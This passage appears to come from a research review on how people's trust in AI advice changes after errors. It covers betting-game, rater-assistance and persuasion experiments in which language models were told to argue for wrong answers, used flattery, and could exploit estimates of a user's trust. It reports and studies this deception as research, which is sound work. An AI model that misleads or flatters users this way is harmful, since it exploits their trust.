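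These lost corrections matter more for training than the average does. Ratings that repeat the model's mistakes could teach a reward model to score those mistakes highly, and Shi and colleagues warn that feedback may then reward wrong or unsafe behaviour even after human review. None of the studies of rater assistance trained a chatbot on the resulting ratings, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour remains an inference.

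An alternative is to divide the work between the AI and raters who don't see its verdicts. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and sent the remaining sentences to raters who saw only evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, though they chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to test it. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In the deception tasks that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate whether its judgement was right.

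### Time limits, old models and hard cases

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for a passage that would take perhaps fifteen to read, so their raters may have approved answers more often than careful raters would. The researchers reply that much of the feedback companies use comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend about a minute on it. They had also dropped 10 of the 45 original raters for the reading task after a trial, mainly for low accuracy or blind agreement, which should have made the remaining group harder to mislead. Jain and colleagues' raters had no time limit, were told to put quality before speed, and averaged about four minutes a sentence, but wrong verdicts still misled them.

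The objection that the models are old is harder to answer. The later studies show that suggestions from newer models can also mislead raters, but they did not compare a model before and after RLHF. It is therefore still unclear whether training today's much stronger models on approval makes their remaining errors more convincing. These models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make may be harder for a person to find.

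All these studies also favoured hard cases. Shi and colleagues excluded datasets on which their screening models scored 70% or more, and Jain and colleagues concentrated on 280 sentences, about 15% of their set. The error rates would be lower in everyday use. But developers most need human judgement on hard cases, because the AI usually doesn't need it on easy ones.

None of these experiments measured what raters did after learning that an answer had misled them. When a rater approved a fabricated statistic, the researchers didn't test whether discovering the fabrication would have made the rater more careful on later questions or simply more suspicious of everything.

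## A betting game on confidently wrong answers, and how slowly trust returned

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study what people do after learning that an AI has misled them. Each player judged 60 answers from what they believed was a question-answering system. The player saw a question, the AI's answer and a confidence score, then decided whether the answer was right or wrong and staked up to 10 cents on that decision. The game revealed the truth after each bet, and the player won or lost the stake, so players learned when the AI had misled them and then kept playing. A session took just under seven minutes on average.

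The AI was simulated. The researchers drew the right and wrong answers at random and had ChatGPT write questions about invented facts, each with a key detail missing so nobody could know the answer. They had first tried real trivia, but some players looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, the confidence score was the only useful clue.

In normal rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these rounds calibrated, though the AI's confidence did not strictly match its accuracy, since every normal answer with a score above 55% was correct. The scores were still very informative, because a player who accepted every answer with a score of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of normal rounds correctly.

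### Five wrong answers in a row

A control group of 39 players saw only normal rounds. Another 30 players saw ten normal rounds, then five incorrect answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal rounds. The misled players staked 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 89%. After the bad answers they earned 4.0 cents a round, while the control group earned 5.2 over the same rounds. The misled players' stakes were about 1.4 cents lower after the bad answers than before them.

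The 78% probably overstates the lasting damage to players' judgement, because it seems to cover the whole game, including five rounds in which anyone who followed the score would lose. A separate breakdown of the later rounds shows that the misled group judged 86% correctly up to round 40 and 90% after that, compared with 92% for the control group in both periods. The misled group's judgement had almost recovered by the end of the game, although the size of their bets had not.

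A stake is also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Players bet on their own verdict, so someone who thought an answer was wrong could stake the full 10 cents on that. A low stake therefore shows doubt about how to read the AI's confidence more than a belief that the AI is usually wrong. Some doubt was reasonable, because players could not know that the fault would not come back.

### From one bad answer to nine

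The researchers repeated the game with one, three, seven and nine confidently incorrect answers:

| Bad answers | Drop in stake | Average stake, up to round 40 / after | Bets correct, up to round 40 / after | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ / 6.8¢ | 92% / 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 0.5¢ (possibly chance) | 6.2¢ / 6.4¢ | 87% / 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ / 5.9¢ | 84% / 82% | 5.0¢ |
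| 5 | 1.4¢ | 5.4¢ / 5.3¢ | 86% / 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ / 5.5¢ | 80% / 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 0.9¢ | 5.6¢ / 5.8¢ | 72% / 84% | 2.9¢ |

One bad answer had no significant effect on stakes, though with only 27 players in that group, the study could have missed a small effect. More than five bad answers did not lower stakes further than five did. After five or more, players judged the AI better late in the game than they had soon after the bad answers, but their stakes hardly changed. Most groups had about 30 players, so differences between groups with similar numbers of bad answers are unreliable. For example, the group with three bad answers earned slightly more than the group with one.

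The table also helps explain why the misled players earned less. A player who stakes *x* cents and is right a share *q* of the time earns roughly *x*(2*q* − 1) cents a round, if the stake is unrelated to the chance of being right. After round 40, this gives about 5.7 cents for the control group and 4.2 for the group with five bad answers. If that group had judged as well as the control group but kept its low stakes, it would still have earned only about 4.5 cents, so most of its remaining shortfall came from lower stakes. For the group with nine bad answers, lower stakes and poorer judgement contributed about equally.

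Caution cost participants money because a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost. Someone who is right 90% of the time earns most, on average, by staking the full 10 cents every round. Even the control group bet well below that. In a hospital, where a wrong decision can do far more harm than a right one does good, the same hesitation might be sensible.

### Right answers given with low confidence

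Another 40 players saw the opposite error. Their five unusual answers were all correct but had confidence scores between 10% and 40%, so a player who followed the scores would have rejected them. These players then bet less than the control group, but the gap was much smaller than after confidently incorrect answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite research in which people were more sympathetic to others who were underconfident, but caution that the same may not hold for machines.

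These players still earned only 4.2 cents a round, close to the 4.0 cents earned by the group that had seen confident errors. The game penalized both mistakes equally, but their consequences often differ in everyday use. A person who doubts a correct but hesitant answer may lose only the time it takes to check, while a person who accepts a confident error may act on it.

### From mathematics to trivia

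Distrust also spread from one subject to another. Two groups of 31 players saw a mix of mathematics and trivia questions, each labelled by type, and saw confidently wrong answers on only one type. Afterwards, stakes fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Players distinguished between the subjects, but more than half of the drop carried over. Users of a general-purpose chatbot may therefore discount good advice on one subject because of errors in another.

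The researchers also predicted players' stakes statistically. Predictions based on the AI's confidence score alone missed by 2.9 cents on average, and adding the player's history reduced the average error to 2.0 cents. The most useful part of that history was the player's average previous stake. This average reflects both the AI's track record and how bold the player was to begin with, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of past errors alone.

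### Learning that the advice was bad

Players in the betting game received ground-truth feedback after every round. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. Their 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some participants learned what the couple had actually done, and others did not.

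The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's prediction divided by how far from it they started. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Feedback raised this weight overall, which makes sense because the AI was usually more accurate than the participants. But after following advice that turned out to be worse than their own first prediction, people gave the AI less weight in their next couple of predictions. People without feedback showed no such drop. This fits the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, where unconfirmed early errors made no meaningful difference.

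Feedback also made people more erratic. They moved past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, up from 8% without feedback, and moved away from it in 7%, up from 3%. Both reduced accuracy, which helps explain why feedback increased reliance much more than it improved people's predictions. Some people were probably reacting to bad luck. If an AI gives a couple a 60% chance of a second date and they decide against one, the forecast may still have been sound. Ahn and colleagues looked for these patterns after the experiment, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the overall rise in reliance.

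### A simple model of slow recovery

Recovery can be slow even if a person gives credit for every good answer. Suppose trust is a person's estimate of how often the AI will succeed. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, can represent that estimate. Before any experience, the person considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the mean is 0.5. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the mean becomes

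Trust = (1 + *as*)/(2 + *as* + *bf*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights of a success and a failure. If *b* is larger than *a*, failures count for more, as the research on algorithm aversion suggests they do.

In an invented example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, ten successes raise trust to 11/12, or 0.92. Five failures then lower it to 11/27, or 0.41. Returning to 0.80 takes 53 further successes, which bring the fraction to 64/80. If failures counted no more than successes, five of them would lower trust only to 0.65, and 13 successes would restore it to 0.80. Nobody has estimated the actual weights from the betting game.

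The example matches the game's slow recovery but not its details. If each normal round counts as a success and each confidently incorrect answer as a failure, trust should climb from 0.41 to 0.78 over the last 45 rounds, but the players' stakes stayed almost flat. Under the formula, nine bad answers should also lower trust much more than five, to 0.28, yet stakes fell no further with nine than with five. Perhaps players decided after a few bad answers that they could not rely on high scores, and revised that opinion only when something surprised them.

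The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If every wrong answer counts, including those given with suitably low confidence, these weights would make a person's trust in an AI that is right 70% of the time fluctuate around 0.44, and long experience would not bring it back to 0.80. A person who understands the confidence scores would lose less trust after a low-confidence error than this assumes.

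### Early and late errors

In this model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, but it does affect how far trust drops after each failure. With the same weights, one failure after two successes lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.43, while one failure after ten successes lowers it only from 0.92 to 0.73. An early error should therefore lower trust more at the time, because the AI has had less chance to build a good record.

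*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this. In its experiment, 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then quickly returned. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that a period of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

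In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that late errors could damage trust more than early ones. Their 364 participants imagined themselves as military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the start, the end or a random point. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a severe error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

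But these participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. By then, those who saw an error at the start had watched 13 correct classifications since, while those who saw it at the end had watched none. The result may therefore show that trust recovers after an early error, rather than that a late error does more damage when it happens. If so, it doesn't contradict Kahr and colleagues. A 2025 student experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance likewise found higher trust after an early error than after a late one, but no difference in reliance.

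Recency cannot be the whole explanation. Severity also mattered, because a mild error at the end left trust at 3.35, higher than the average for severe errors at any point. The setting mattered too. Freel and colleagues found clear differences among the military groups but none among the social media groups. When they left out the groups that saw no error, the evidence that timing and severity reinforced each other weakened enough that chance could explain it.

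The quick recovery in the legal cases can also be reconciled with the betting game. Kahr and colleagues studied occasional errors in a system that mostly performed well, whereas the lasting damage in the game followed several confident errors in a row. A single bad answer did little damage in the game either. The scale of the failure may therefore matter more than when it occurs, although the two experiments also differed in task, stakes and measures of trust.

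### Apologies, explanations and better performance

The AI in the betting game carried on after its errors without apologising or explaining what went wrong, as a real assistant could. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested the effect of an explanation on 294 people in South Korea, who received three rounds of simulated investment advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Some received wrong advice in the second round and saw on screen that the investment had lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation of the cause, the system's limits and how to treat later advice.

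Trust fell sharply after the error, but by the third round it had risen above its starting level. It went from 4.50 to 4.75 among people who received an explanation and from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who did not, though the rise in the group without explanations could be due to chance. Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because people who received one regained more trust between the second and third rounds.

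Their averages make that conclusion doubtful. Both groups began and ended at almost the same level, so the larger recovery must come mainly from a lower score in the second round, which people gave before they read the explanation. One correct round may have repaired trust about as well without the explanation. Trust also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people whose advice had been right all along, which suggests that some of the increase came from getting used to the task.

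Attempts to repair trust can also affect trust and reliance differently. In a 2026 experiment reported by TU Dortmund, a conversational AI failed in front of 261 participants and then gave either a human-like response or an explanation of how the system worked. Both restored trust ratings to a similar degree, but people who received the explanation were more likely to keep using the system, which is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

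*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare chatbot apologies, and they generally preferred those that explained the mistake to routine or empathetic ones. This preference doesn't show whether the apologies changed what people did next. In about a fifth of comments about invented answers, people said their future trust would depend on how the AI performed, and in nearly as many they expressed a loss of trust. For biased answers, people made their trust conditional in only about 2% of comments and described the error as minor in 40%.

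Research on robots suggests that performance affects trust more than wording does. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust before the task, then after a success, a planned failure, an expressive apology and a short reflection. The apology regained some trust, but success and failure affected trust most. The regained trust soon faded among participants aged 18 to 24 but lasted better among those aged 25 to 30. A rating taken immediately after an apology can therefore overstate how much trust has returned.

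*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), reviewing earlier work on robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise can reduce trust more than making no promise. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes similar findings, but adds that trust can exceed its original level when a system shows that it has improved. This is encouraging for systems with ordinary faults, but a deceitful suggester could also regain trust by behaving well for a while. People who have met runs of false explanations also have reason to doubt the next one.

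### Adjusting advice to the user's trust

Apologies and improved performance are meant to raise trust, but an assistant can also change how it gives advice to suit a person's current level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence score, chose again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

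Trust in one round was closely related to reliance in the next. When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis and was wrong, the doctor switched to its answer 26% of the time if trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, doctors rejected its advice 68% of the time if trust was low and 40% otherwise. Doctors with less trust in the AI followed less of its bad advice, but they also rejected more of its good advice.

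The researchers therefore had the AI add a short explanation supporting its answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance and the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance, among both laypeople and doctors. Showing supporting explanations in every round helped less and made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because the explanations also made the AI's wrong answers more convincing.

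A forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing people a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not make them more willing to accept good advice when trust was low.

In another experiment, people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. In rounds with very low or very high trust, adapting the advice raised final accuracy from 58% to 68%. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. The rounds in the two groups may not be fully comparable, though, because an explanation that restores a doubtful user's trust also removes that user's later rounds from the low-trust set.

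People don't normally rate their trust after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the record of right and wrong answers. An estimate based on how much more accurate the AI had been than the user over the whole session had a correlation of only 0.25 with reported trust. Running averages that gave more weight to recent answers reached 0.43, and a trained statistical model reached 0.51. None could reliably identify moments of very high or very low trust. The improvement from weighting recent answers more heavily is another sign that a simple count of successes and failures, like the one in the Beta formula, doesn't fully account for trust.

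The researchers also warn that an assistant could use knowledge of a person's trust to manipulate them. An explanation that persuades a sceptical user to accept good advice could do the same for bad advice. Even a rough estimate of trust may help a deceitful assistant decide when to mislead someone, and in one trivia experiment a lying AI teammate exploited a model of people's trust.

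## Conversations with an adviser that is always wrong

The simulated AI in the betting game gave an answer and a confidence score, but players could not discuss the answer with it. A chatbot can give reasons and respond to objections, so a person who has caught one of its errors may still find its next argument convincing. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to resist a chatbot that always argues for the wrong answer.

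### Five chats and a track record

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. Many of the questions mislead people, such as one that asks which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it also moves forward). Students got about 49% of the questions right, roughly the score expected from guessing.

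Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, and the researchers told it which answer to defend.

The first four chats gave the adviser its track record. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The researchers chose questions that the participant had answered confidently, two of them correctly and two incorrectly, and had the adviser agree with the participant on two and disagree on two. In the fifth chat the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer:

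| Participant's answer to the fifth question | Adviser | Correct answers revealed? | Switched, adviser right in all four earlier chats | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident and correct | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
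| Confident and correct | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| Confident, right or wrong | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Confident, right or wrong | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### When participants learned the right answers

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each chat and quickly began to treat the advisers differently. In chats where the adviser disagreed with the student, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% in the first chat to 95% in the fourth, while the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%.

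The always-wrong adviser then succeeded 61% of the time in the fifth chat. This probably happened because the fifth question was one that participants had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Some of them would have changed their minds without any advice. By the chance formula given earlier, about 40% would have switched anyway. If *b* is that share and the adviser wins over a share *k* of everyone else, then

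Persuasion = *b* + (1 − *b*)*k*.

With *b* = 0.4, a persuasion rate of 61% means the always-wrong adviser won over about 35% of the people who would otherwise have kept their answer. The always-right adviser won over about 92%. These estimates are rough because they assume that a distrusted adviser never stops anyone from switching.

Following the adviser on this question did little harm because the adviser, whatever its record, was right about as often as participants were on their own, which was about half the time. Participants' accuracy fell from 51% before the fifth chat to 47% after it.

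### When nobody told them

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students but never revealed the correct answers. The adviser's record made no difference. It persuaded 89% of participants after four wrong answers, compared with 90% after four right ones, and its success did not change noticeably during the session. This fits the emissions experiment, where early errors that nobody confirmed had no meaningful effect on annotators.

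Jones and colleagues had expected people to pick up some clues to the adviser's quality, because earlier research had found that they could. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser's estimates. An estimate of 1450 for the US constitution, for example, would have shown them that the adviser was unreliable. A choice between two options reveals much less about the adviser's quality, and a chatbot can make even an implausible choice sound reasonable.

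The design also removed a clue that people often have in everyday life. Suppose 90% of someone's confident answers are right. On two-option questions, an always-wrong adviser would dispute 90% of those answers and an always-right adviser would dispute 10%, so the person could soon tell them apart. In the experiment, both advisers disputed exactly half, so participants could recognise the bad adviser only by its arguments. This balance was meant to isolate the effect of feedback, but it makes the result most relevant to subjects on which people are often confidently mistaken. That was true of these questions, since 45% of the answers that participants in the four experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

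Participants resisted some of the bad arguments. In the first four chats, when the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But this did not make them more sceptical in the fifth chat. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

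People can become more sceptical when they know the subject better. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People scored 70% alone, 82% on questions where Claude argued for the right answer and 55% where it argued for the wrong one. But Claude's success rate in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with right answers showed no clear decline.

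Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions less often on later questions (61% of the time, down from 73%) once they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude argued against. Some questions were easy, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Someone who knows the answer can use it to judge the adviser. Well-informed people may also resist advice more in general, which could explain part of the drop.

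### Talking people out of a confident right answer

The first two experiments took place at different times, so feedback may not have been the only difference between them. Both also tested participants on answers that the participants barely believed. The third experiment addressed both problems. It randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and its fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with confidence averaging 95%. The adviser therefore had to argue for a wrong answer, and by the chance formula, fewer than 3% of participants would have switched answers without the adviser.

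With feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of participants if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Those 48% had been almost certain of a correct answer before the adviser talked them out of it.

Half the participants saw a one-line hint from an AI assistant instead of chatting with the adviser. The hint named one option as correct and gave no reasons. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. The source's track record still mattered when participants received feedback, since 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and only 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong.

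Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people may simply learn how well the adviser's choices predict the right answer, as they might with a weather forecast. Rapport may add little to that learning. The statistical test found no clear difference between conversation and hints in how much a good record raised the odds of persuasion, though with about 50 people in each group it could have missed a moderate one. On the raw figures, a good record multiplied those odds by about 8 in conversation and 5 for hints. The gap looks larger in percentage points, with a good record raising persuasion by 46 points in conversation and 19 for hints.

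The 6% does not show how people used the bad hints. When there are only two options, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who spots the pattern can choose the opposite. The source always disagreed on the last question, so people who ignored it and people who deliberately did the opposite would both have kept their answer.

Across these three experiments, students who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects than other students. Those who said they disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade.

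### Language models and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The researchers did not tell the 263 adults in the United States who received advice which kind of adviser they had. The human advisers were other participants who, like GPT-5, had to defend an assigned answer. In 48% of cases, that answer contradicted the human adviser's own earlier answer. Everyone receiving advice saw the correct answer after each chat. No adviser was always wrong this time, and the experiment compared advisers who gave four right answers with advisers who gave two.

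GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first chat, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%. Almost half of the people who talked to GPT-5 were supposed to talk to a person but found no partner in time. Leaving them out did not change the result.

Only GPT-5 clearly gained from a good record. In the fifth chat, it persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, a difference too small to rule out chance. People noticed that the human advisers with a perfect record had made fewer errors, but did not rate them as clearly more reliable.

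Poor explanations may be why the human advisers got less credit than the chatbot. Many of them did not understand the answer they had to defend. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the chats where their assigned answer was true, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An adviser who gives the right answer with an argument like that may seem lucky, so the answer does little for their reputation. The experiment therefore does not show that people would give a human expert less credit than a chatbot for the same record.

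GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'. The researchers had slowed its replies, so people waited about as long for GPT-5 as for a human adviser, but they got much more text each time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of difference matters. Their AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. But an AI limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

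The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Longer messages therefore give a chatbot more chances to persuade, and its false claims may not put people off.

Trust in GPT-5 was already high, so a good record could raise it only a little. The planned comparison showed no clear rise between the first chat (83%) and the fifth (90%). That comparison was poor because GPT-5 defended the true answer in most of the first chats but only half of the fifth. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, trust rose from 74% to 90%, but the evidence for a rise was weak. Participants generally seemed to trust GPT-5 from the start and to lose that trust only when feedback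 showed that it was wrong.

### Mistake or instruction

At the end of each experiment, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong and how likely two explanations were: that it had made errors, and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, the ratings on seven-point scales were:

| Adviser's earlier record | How often wrong | Likely made errors | Likely instructed to mislead |
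|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Half right | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Participants clearly knew which advisers were often wrong, but thought ignorance and malice were about equally likely explanations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling the two apart. They worry that people will mistake the behaviour of an AI working against them for honest error and be less careful than they should be.

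The ratings support a narrower conclusion. An adviser can follow instructions to mislead and also make mistakes, so participants could reasonably rate both explanations highly. An average of 5.9 also means that many participants suspected the adviser had been instructed to mislead them, although the consent form had told them that the study involved some deception. Most importantly, every adviser in the experiment was following instructions, so researchers would need to show participants both an erring adviser and a deceitful one to find out whether people can tell them apart.

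When nothing hints at deception, people may think of error first. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) looked at a conversation in which an AI invented details for a holiday. They described factual errors or a failure to do the job much more often than an intention to deceive. This was a small interview-style study, and the AI had not been told to lie.

The best response depends on whether the adviser is wrong because it lacks ability or because someone has told it to mislead. A person who thinks the adviser is bad at physics might still ask it about history. If someone has told it to mislead, its good answers on history are no reason to trust it.

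Recognising a bad adviser was also not enough to stop people from following it. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser had just persuaded 61% of participants, yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail: a person's stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much they rely on it. The last seems to have happened here, at least in part. But people gave the rating after learning whether the fifth answer was right, and some had switched only because they were guessing.

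### When the truth has an advantage

If false claims were harder to defend than true ones, people would have some protection against a deceitful adviser even without feedback. Jones and colleagues looked for this difference in 677 chats with language models. They used only first and fifth chats in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from the adviser's record whether it was right this time.

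Overall, the models succeeded 81% of the time when defending the truth and 71% when defending a falsehood. The difference depended on how sure the participant was:

| Participant's initial confidence | Wrong, and adviser defends the truth | Right, and adviser defends a falsehood | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% persuaded | 82% persuaded | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% persuaded | 60% persuaded | 17 points |

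According to these estimates from a statistical model, confidence protected people mainly when they were right. People who are sure of a correct answer often know a reason for it and can test the adviser's argument against that reason. When people are sure of a wrong answer, their reason may not hold up against a good explanation. People who are unsure have little to test the adviser's argument against.

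People also seem to have needed a conversation to tell true advice from false. One-line hints were no more persuasive when they were true than when they were false, perhaps because they contained no argument that people could check for flaws.

GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when a false answer was too hard to defend. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the chats in which it had to argue for day 5. The models conceded in 8% of all chats in which they defended a falsehood. Leaving out concessions made the overall advantage of truth small enough to be due to chance, but the link with confidence remained. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 chats, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

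The advantage of true answers over false ones was larger for human advisers than for GPT-5. In the fifth chat, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves, succeeding 26% of the time. People may find it hard to argue convincingly for something they believe is false.

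Another possible explanation is that the language models argue better for whatever they would say if asked directly, which was usually the true answer. If so, a model that had learned a falsehood during training might defend it just as well as the truth.

Even a clear advantage for truth may not make people much more accurate. Take people who are 90% confident, of whom 55% are right, as in these experiments, and give them an adviser who always disagrees. If it persuades 60% of those who are right and 77% of those who are wrong, then

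Accuracy afterwards = 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.77 ≈ 57%.

The 17-point advantage raises accuracy by only about 2 points, because the adviser also leads participants to abandon many right answers. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for beliefs that people cared about more. Participants talked with a version of GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. In the first study, belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale, then rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Truth did have an advantage in the largest shifts, as 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory,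 compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

Participants' trust in AI rose after both kinds of chat, but slightly more after the misleading ones. The misled participants then had a second conversation, in which they learned what had happened and received corrections to the false claims. This lowered their belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. Prompt correction can therefore undo a false belief, but somebody has to know it is needed.

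### What flattery can explain

Jones and colleagues also checked a language model's labels against those of human readers, then had it label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. They looked for tactics linked to success when a language model disagreed with a participant. Flattery, such as praise for the participant's logic, was most consistently linked to success. In most of these analyses, the link held after they accounted for other tactics.

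An adviser may compliment someone because that person has already started to agree, so the compliment may not have caused the agreement. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and adjusted for features of the participant's preceding message, including its length and whether it expressed disagreement. Opening with flattery was still associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. For an adviser that normally succeeded 70% of the time, that would correspond to a success rate of about 85%.

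This rules out a simple version of the objection, in which flattery comes only after the participant has given in. But the adviser may have responded to something in the first message that the researchers did not measure, such as a friendly tone that also marks people who are easy to persuade. Only an experiment that randomly assigned flattery could settle the question. Flattery does not seem essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

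Experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, give mixed evidence that it increases trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported more trust in the competence and morality of a model that affirmed them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants trusted a deliberately objective assistant less than an ordinary one, but they did not clearly trust two sycophantic versions more than the ordinary one. Both studies also tested assistants that take the user's side, whereas a flattering adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues praised people while telling them they were wrong.

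### Students, short chats and older models

The first three experiments tested students at one American university. Most were about 21, and they earned no money for correct answers. The adults in the fourth experiment also learned from feedback, but no adults were tested without it, so the evidence that people cannot recognise a bad adviser without feedback comes only from the students. More motivated people might check an argument more carefully, though Claude still misled many of the quiz takers who earned money for correct answers.

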